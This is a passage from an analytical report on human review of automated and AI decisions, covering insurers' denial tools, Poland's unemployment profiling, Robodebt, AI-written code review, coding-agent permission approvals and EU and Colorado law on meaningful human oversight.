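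Some differences between checkers are also useful. In the painkiller exercise, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while doctors were better at noticing allergies. A mixed pair could catch more errors than two people with the same habits. Training both groups to notice allergies and expiry dates would be an improvement, but training doctors only to work like nurses would leave patients with allergies worse off. Long experience and a shared rulebook don't necessarily remove such differences. Frost's *Audit Partner Style* cites research from outside the United States in which individual auditors had recognisable styles that affected their clients' accounts, though some of that evidence didn't clearly show whether the partner's style mattered more than the office's.

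None of the training studies measured whether people became better at giving reasons for a decision, which is what answerability requires. Catch rates can't measure this, since a reviewer may reject a seeded error only because it resembles one from last week's practice. An office could test it by giving several reviewers the same difficult file, such as that of the man who missed his appointment because his sister was in labour. Each would decide alone and write down why, and then they would meet to compare answers. Two reviewers could reach different decisions and both do well, because the trainer would assess whether each had found the relevant facts, considered how the case looked to the claimant and to others, and could respond to a colleague who disagreed.

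## Human review in systems already in use

Organisations rarely disclose how their reviewers work, so much of the evidence about systems in use has come from journalists, courts and public inquiries. That evidence usually lacks at least one of six facts that help in judging a case: what the system produced, what the reviewer saw, how long she took, how often she disagreed with the system, what her employer rewarded, and who answered for the result.

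### Two health insurers

At the American insurer Cigna, a program called PxDx checked whether the company accepted the test or treatment on each claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor had to sign the denial. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

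That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors could have spent 90 seconds each on about one claim in 75, but only by ignoring the rest. So if the figures are right, almost no claims received individual review.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody was refused care, since the check came after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill. In 2024, a former Cigna doctor, Debby Day, told ProPublica that managers had pressed her to review other kinds of cases too quickly and threatened to fire her. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews. Patients sued over PxDx in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

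The dispute over UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Care coordinators follow the patient's progress, and medical directors, who are doctors, review decisions to stop paying. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target for how closely stays should match the estimates. According to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days.

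One per cent of a 17-day estimate is about four hours. A coordinator can hardly time discharges that precisely, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. But to meet an average, staff must offset each patient who stays three days longer than predicted with others who leave earlier than predicted. If STAT's account is right, staff had a reason to follow the estimate even when they doubted it, so close agreement with the tool would not be evidence that it was accurate.

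UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool helps inform families and care providers about what the patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first major ruling, on 13 February 2025, let the claims for breach of contract continue (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions,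 and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise. The court has not yet decided whether it did, and the order expressly leaves for later whether nH Predict was used to decide coverage.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. However, UnitedHealth introduced the tool together with a new contractor and new procedures, and any of these changes could have raised the rate.

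The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over the performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, of the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care, and to name the members of its internal AI Review Board. When the plaintiffs asked who had been involved in the decisions to end coverage, the company said a full list would include thousands of current and former employees. The court accepted that the number was large but ruled that naming only the doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases was not enough. UnitedHealth's objection illustrates the problem of many hands. A patient whose coverage ended dealt with only one or two of those thousands, and more than two years into the lawsuit the two sides were still arguing over how many employees the company had to name.

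The plaintiffs also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members paid premiums for a promised process of claims review and received something worth less. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because the court asked both sides in September to propose further changes to the timetable.

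### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. A job-centre employee entered each person's details and interview answers, and software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, qualified for little help. The employee could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that employees did so in only 0.58% of cases.

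The reviewers had an advantage over Cigna's doctors because they had the person in front of them. Niklas later said overrides were rare because reviewers lacked time, feared what supervisors would say and believed the computer was objective. These explanations are plausible, but the 0.58% override rate isn't enough to confirm them. An employee could also have influenced a profile by how she recorded someone's answers, which the statistics would not have counted as an override.

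Individual employees were not held accountable for the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it because the government had used a regulation, rather than the required statute, to set out what data to collect. The ruling led the government to abandon the system in 2019, but the Tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone had been checking the profiles.

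### What an override rate can and can't show

People often cite Poland's figure as proof of rubber-stamping, and they may be right. But a low override rate fits an accurate system as well as it fits an inattentive reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they change. Then:

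override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three invented job centres that would all report Poland's 0.58%:

| Outputs that are wrong (*e*) | Wrong outputs changed (*c*) | Correct outputs changed (*f*) | Override rate | Wrong outputs that take effect, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 0% | 0.58% | 42 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.58% | 1,942 |
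| 10% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 994 |

The reviewers in the top row do fairly well with a good system. Those in the middle row let nearly everything through. In the bottom row, employees change profiles at random, so their overrides are unrelated to whether the system was wrong. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the three offices apart. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to raise *f*.

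To separate them, an office needs an estimate of *e* that doesn't depend on the reviewers. It can get one by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. It can estimate *c* by seeding errors or rechecking approved cases, and rechecking overridden cases helps to estimate *f*. In Poland this would have required some agreement on the right profile, which is harder to settle than whether a payslip matches a declared income.

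An average review time of 1.2 seconds rules out careful reading, but even ten minutes doesn't prove that a reviewer read carefully. The students who looked at circuit boards after a robot had checked them showed this.

Reversal rates on appeal can also mislead. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, then of 100,000 denials, about 200 were appealed and at least 180 of those were reversed, which is a serious failure for those patients. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 denials may be lower. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred of them would give a much better estimate of that rate.

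Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls to its child-protection hotline by the risk to the child, and staff decide which calls to investigate. After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they reported that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

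This is good evidence that review can work outside a laboratory. The staff didn't know which scores were faulty, so their disagreement must have come from something else they knew about the case. They had details of the call and could look up the family's records, whereas a reviewer who sees only the system's summary has little to check it against. But staff still followed some wrong scores, and "wrong" here means different from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not the score was wrong about the child. Even so, the study rightly tests whether overrides rise when errors do.

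### Robodebt, where hardly anyone checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking of individual cases. Before it, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year between welfare and tax records. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 investigations a week. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a likely debt. The recipient then had to prove otherwise.

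Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for those when she earned nothing. An official who opened her file would have seen that the job ended in December. The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government stopped relying on averaged income in 2019.

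The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, had failed to act on warnings that the scheme was unlawful. In a sealed chapter, it referred other matters to bodies that could take action against individuals.

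In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission concluded that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two of them, Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Leon said she had acted as fast as she could to end the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how the commission had reached it.

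Blame therefore moved up the hierarchy, the reverse of what happens in a moral crumple zone. One likely reason is that the debts carried no reviewer's name, so inquiries had to ask who had designed and approved the scheme. This took years, though, and nobody who gave evidence could explain why a particular person had received a particular debt, because in most cases nobody had considered that person's case, or made what Elden calls a marked decision, before the letter went out.

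Human review of every debt would not necessarily have saved her. If managers had told staff to accept averaged income as proof, a conscientious reviewer who followed the instruction would have approved the same unlawful debts. Some staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in early 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people didn't owe, but those with the power to stop it did not act, and it continued for more than two years.

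### Twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

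The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

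The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. Later, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them and commented on about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn against concluding more than that. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the people or programs approving the merges have changed. Reversals, like overrides, happen only after somebody notices a fault. Neither measure covers code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

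When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The people who reviewed AI-written code seem to have looked at it at least as closely as at other code, but there were too few of them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in the code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell in pull requests with and without detectable AI involvement. Longer pull requests would lower this figure even if people commented as often, so the decline is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. The decline in both groups also suggests that reviewers who are short of time review everything less closely, including their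 colleagues' work.

### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before deleting a file. This makes the user a reviewer while she is trying to finish her own project. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the "approval fatigue" that can follow, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that users are more willing to disagree when asked one substantial question than when asked a stream of small ones. These rates don't measure how well users catch errors, because most requests are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. Even a good plan protects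 her only if the agent follows it.

The company therefore ran a test with a known correct answer. It paid 1,053 testers, through a research firm, to work on coding tasks, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

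People and software together would have done barely better than the software alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the automated check let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a tired reviewer added very little as a second check.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most individual approvals with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a month of her own work. Yet developers voluntarily give up some of this control. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals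 in about 20% of sessions, and they allow it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in live use. Asking people fewer questions and saving their attention for the important ones makes sense if the software can identify which those are.

### Peer reviews that nobody can defend

A scientist who submits an AI-written review of a colleague's paper is also checking an AI system's output. She may agree with every word and be able to defend it, or she may be passing on objections she doesn't understand. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the second case "unowned judgment", meaning that AI has shaped an evaluation that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

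The machine-learning conference ICML tried to regulate reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Its strict rules banned them entirely, while a more permissive set allowed help with understanding a paper and polishing the prose. The organisers later used hidden prompts to identify reviews that seemed to break the strict rules, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects that detecting AI use reveals little about which judgements the reviewer delegated, or whether she could defend them. The objection is fair, but a conference also has to enforce rules its reviewers have accepted, and it is easier to find traces of a language model than to tell whether someone understood a paper.

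Ye instead proposes marking the judgements that a person must own. In peer review, these include whether the work is new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. The reviewer must be able to explain each judgement, endorse it, answer challenges to it and correct it if it proves wrong. This requirement is close to answerability but adds a duty of repair. Ye's proposal also allows the reviewer to adopt a criticism that the AI generated first, provided she has assessed it independently.

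The paper argues from illustrative cases and doesn't count how many reviews have no one who can answer for them. A conference could estimate the number by asking a random sample of reviewers to spend ten minutes defending their main objection to an editor. It would learn less by asking whether they had used AI. Ye cites interviews with Chinese journalists who hid their use of AI from colleagues because it might look like laziness, and reviewers who risk having their work rejected have at least as good a reason to hide theirs.

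### Checking a summary

Reviewing a score differs from reviewing an analysis. When a police system rates someone's risk of reoffending, an officer can add what she knows about the person and decide whether the score makes sense. When a language model summarises a case file, it does work the officer would have done herself. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that she can then find an error only if she already knows the correct analysis or works it out from the file. The force therefore can't keep the safeguard without losing the time it hoped to save.

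A model's explanation of its own output may not help the reviewer. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models gave fluent explanations that did not reflect how they had produced their answers. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence about how it behaves in particular policing tasks. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains an argument rather than measurements of officers at work.

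The dilemma is real but less absolute than they suggest. Suppose a police officer takes an hour to read a set of witness statements and half an hour to summarise them. An AI system writes a summary in seconds, with a page reference for every claim. Checking the references might take 15 minutes and would expose invented or distorted claims, but it would not reveal that the summary had left out an alibi. To find that, the officer has to read the statements. Full review can therefore save at most the half-hour of writing, a third of the original 90 minutes, compared with 75 minutes if she checks only the references.

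An officer who interviewed the witnesses herself already knows about the alibi and may notice within a minute that the summary omits it. A colleague who receives the summary from a queue would have to spend the hour reading. Making reviewers interchangeable therefore adds time to the review of this kind of output, and if a force sets the same time limit for both officers, only the one who did the interviews will properly check the summary.

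## What the law asks of a human reviewer

When a quota leaves a reviewer no time to read a file, a court or regulator may have to decide whether anyone reviewed it. The EU's AI Act lists what reviewers must be able to do. European data protection law and new rules in Colorado instead concern how much a person contributed to a particular decision.

### The AI Act's list

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or stop essential benefits, so the benefits office's system would qualify. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

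- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

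Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The benefits office could teach its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and keep the 90-second limit. A regulator might reply that support includes time, and that nobody can effectively oversee cases at that speed. That reading is sensible, but courts can't test it until the duties apply. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a modest demand, since people can feel that they are checking hard and still miss errors.

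The duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

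The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Laux had questioned the number two in the draft, but the final text keeps it. Requiring separate checks is useful because there is evidence that a second checker may look less carefully after seeing a reliable colleague's answer. But the article doesn't expressly require the deployer to hide the first answer from the second person. EU or national law can also lift the rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a false match could do the most harm.

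For these biometric systems, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified each match. The Act has no equivalent requirement for benefits systems, so a benefits office could continue to record a reviewer as "reviewer 14".

### Who has to comply

All of these duties fall on organisations. A large company that neglects Article 14 as a supplier or Article 26 as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so the benefits office might face no fine. The Act sets no penalty for an employee who approves a bad recommendation. Her employer could discipline her, though, and national law determines whether anyone can sue her.

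Under Article 86, the man who lost his disability benefit could ask the office for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office could send him an explanation that the reviewer had never seen. In the terms used earlier, the Act makes the office more accountable without making the reviewer answerable.

### When a person's part is too small to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. Because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, organisations have a reason to put a reviewer at the end of the process. European regulators therefore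 warned in 2018 that token human involvement would not be enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

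The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score it didn't understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand the score, would owe no explanation because it had made no decision. The ruling closes this gap by giving the agency duties of its own. It leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score to be drawing "strongly" on it. A loan officer who regularly lends to people with poor scores after reading their files probably isn't drawing strongly on the score, but many banks will fall between her and the bank in the case.

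In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers whom its software flagged for fraud. The company said that its staff investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, the company had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had.

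The two courts heard much the same account of Uber's procedure but differed mainly in how much proof they expected. The appeal ruling shows that adding a second reviewer doesn't make a review genuine. An office relying on its 20 reviewers in such a case would need evidence of what they know and what they did, not just a log of approvals.

The EU has since gone further for drivers and couriers with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline these reviewers for doing so. This protection addresses the EDPS's worry that reviewers hold back for fear of the consequences, and it is more explicit than anything in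 Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### Colorado's presumption

It is hard to know whether a score influenced someone who saw it, and even that person may not know. Colorado deals with this by presuming that it did.

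Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers important decisions in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and public benefits when an automated output "materially influences" them, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews.

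The Colorado Attorney General's office published a first version of the presumption in August, in the Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under that draft, the office would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The rules that the department adopted on 19 November are tougher. According to the text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the presumption applies if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can now offer its disagreement with the output as evidence against the presumption.

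The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, though the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

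A benefits office under the same rules would struggle to show that 90 seconds was the time reasonably necessary for a review. Colorado's law mentions time explicitly, whereas under the AI Act a regulator would have to interpret the word "support" as including time.

The adopted rules require that a reviewer has the power to override an output, and they also require evidence of how she used it. On this point they are better than the easier test that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, had argued for, based on whether she can override the output and not on whether she routinely does. The Chamber is right that the frequency of overrides is poor evidence, but a reviewer who approves everything unread has the same power to override as a colleague who reads every file.

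### How small is a trivial factor?

The August notice offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the stricter one, an output was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." Under the looser one, it could be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role than the output did.

An AI score can decide the outcome even when it has a small weight. Suppose an employer gives interviews a weight of 80% and the AI score 20%. Ana gets 70 for her interview and 50 from the AI, and Ben gets 68 and 70. Ben's total is 68.4 and Ana's is 66, so the AI score puts Ben ahead even though Ana did better in the interview.

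| Candidate | Interview (80%) | AI score (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 50 | 66.0 |
| Ben | 68 | 70 | 68.4 |

Ana gave the better interview, but Ben gets the job because of the AI score. Under the looser definition, the employer could argue that the score was a trivial factor because the interview counted for four times as much. The Act also requires that the output affect the outcome, but meeting that condition alone doesn't help Ana, since the Act applies only if an output meets both conditions.

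The evidence Staney lists from the adopted rules is very similar to the evidence listed under the looser definition. It can show that the decision-maker did serious work of her own, but not that the score had no influence on her. The stricter option mentioned better evidence, a judgement she recorded before the output was available. As in the heart-sound experiment, this would show what she thought before the AI could influence her.

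The presumption determines only whether the Act applies. If the employer rebuts it by showing that its reviewer was careful, the applicant has no right under the Act to an explanation or a second review. This makes sense if the Act is meant to regulate the influence of machines, but it does little to help an applicant who wants to know why a careful person rejected her.

California goes further in this direction. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the state's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January, cover only systems that decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that meets this test escapes the regulations, so it has a strong incentive to add a reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review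 article, lists such "regulatory arbitrage" among the ways that law encourages organisations to use human reviewers.

Colorado's law also has a gap because it excludes tools used "solely" to prepare material for a human reviewer, for example by summarising or translating it. A summary that omits a doctor's letter can mislead a reviewer more than a score does, yet the tool's supplier might claim the exclusion. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that the implementing rules also cover outputs that narrow the information a decision-maker considers. The claimant could therefore argue that the tool did more than summarise, and so was not used "solely" to prepare material.

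### A second review, with a name on it

Someone who receives an unfavourable decision under Colorado's Act can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide if it is commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), describes this review most fully. Under the draft, the reviewer must, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer must be trained in the subject and work without help from AI. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, whom the deployer must protect from retaliation.

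The draft also requires a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the time of the review, the evidence she had, and her written justification. A log entry for "reviewer 14" would not meet this requirement. The applicant must receive reasons specific to the evidence, not just a description of how the system works. These provisions come closer to requiring answerability than anything in the AI Act, because the reviewer has to produce reasons without the system's help. Staney confirms that the adopted rules keep the ban on AI assistance and give deployers 45 days to complete the review.

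Other parts of the draft require less. In one example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked correctly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft lets her stop there without examining the underlying evidence, so she never considers whether the customer deserved credit. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal proves that the reviewer had the power to change the decision, but she could reverse a correct decision without reading the file.

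A deployer that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. One factor in the draft is the availability of qualified reviewers, so a company that has trained very few might cite the shortage it created. The regulator would have to weigh that shortage against the harm to the applicant.

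As in Europe, organisations bear the responsibility. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*, the Act sets out how courts may divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. The Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that October's interim draft made employers responsible even when a staffing firm's AI tool produced the shortlist.

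Enforcement may be slow. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that individuals have no right to sue under it. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes a court order that bars the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

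### Ben Green's objection

Most of these laws assume that a well-supported reviewer can catch a system's errors. Ben Green disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring meaningful human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies shift the blame to the staff who operate it.

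Green proposed starting with the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

The benefits office would have to run a trial before it bought the system. If it planted errors in the queue and gave reviewers 90 seconds per file, it might find that they caught 60% of the errors. It would then have to tell the public to expect 48 wrong decisions a day, and defend that figure before it stopped any payments.

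Later law has addressed part of this. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some companies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, and the deployer must notify a regulator of the results. But the deployer doesn't have to prove that the oversight works, and nobody votes on it. Colorado's rules call for evidence about review from deployers, but that evidence concerns particular decisions they have already made. In the Uber case, the court likewise examined oversight after the drivers had lost their accounts.

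Green's proposal would be slow, and few forms of oversight could pass his test today because so few field studies exist. He could reply that an agency shouldn't rely on a safeguard it can't show works. That is persuasive when a decision could stop someone's income, but less so where the existing process is worse than the AI-assisted one. Officials working without AI make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare decisions made with and without it.

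### Should the reviewer pay?

To win compensation for negligence, the man who lost his benefit would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his loss. Courts in some countries rarely allow such claims over benefit decisions and expect people to appeal instead, but the reasoning still helps to decide who should bear the cost.

In an American case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care. Someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

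*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that spending 30 more seconds on each file would raise a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 70%. Over 300 files a day, this takes 2.5 hours and costs €75 at €30 an hour. She would catch 0.6 more errors a day, and if each costs a claimant €1,000, the extra time prevents €600 of harm. A reasonable office would pay for it. But the reviewer can't take the extra time herself, because at two minutes a file she would clear only 225 files in her 7.5-hour day and miss her quota by 75. By this test, it was negligent to set the quota that high.

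Making her pay would also achieve little. If she misses 2.4 errors a day, the losses come to €528,000 over 220 working days. She could never pay this, so beyond a certain point the threat of larger damages wouldn't change what she does. The manager would have less reason to fix the quota because the reviewer would take the blame, as in a moral crumple zone. Fear of damages, like fear of complaints, could also lead reviewers to continue payments they should stop.

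The reply is that a person who can't be held liable has less reason to check. The office's insurer pays whether or not she reads the file, and she may be the only one who could have noticed the payslip. The experiments on accountability give this some support, though their results were mixed. Participants expected to have to explain themselves at most, and none risked paying damages, so the experiments support questioning reviewers about their work more than suing them.

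As a compromise, Article 34 of the German constitution generally makes the state or public body liable when an official it employs breaches a duty to a citizen. The employer can recover the money from the official only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. A reviewer who had 90 seconds for each file and missed a contradictory payslip would probably owe nothing. One who had ten minutes for each file and approved every one unread for months might have to pay. A reviewer's record on seeded errors would help a court tell the two cases apart.
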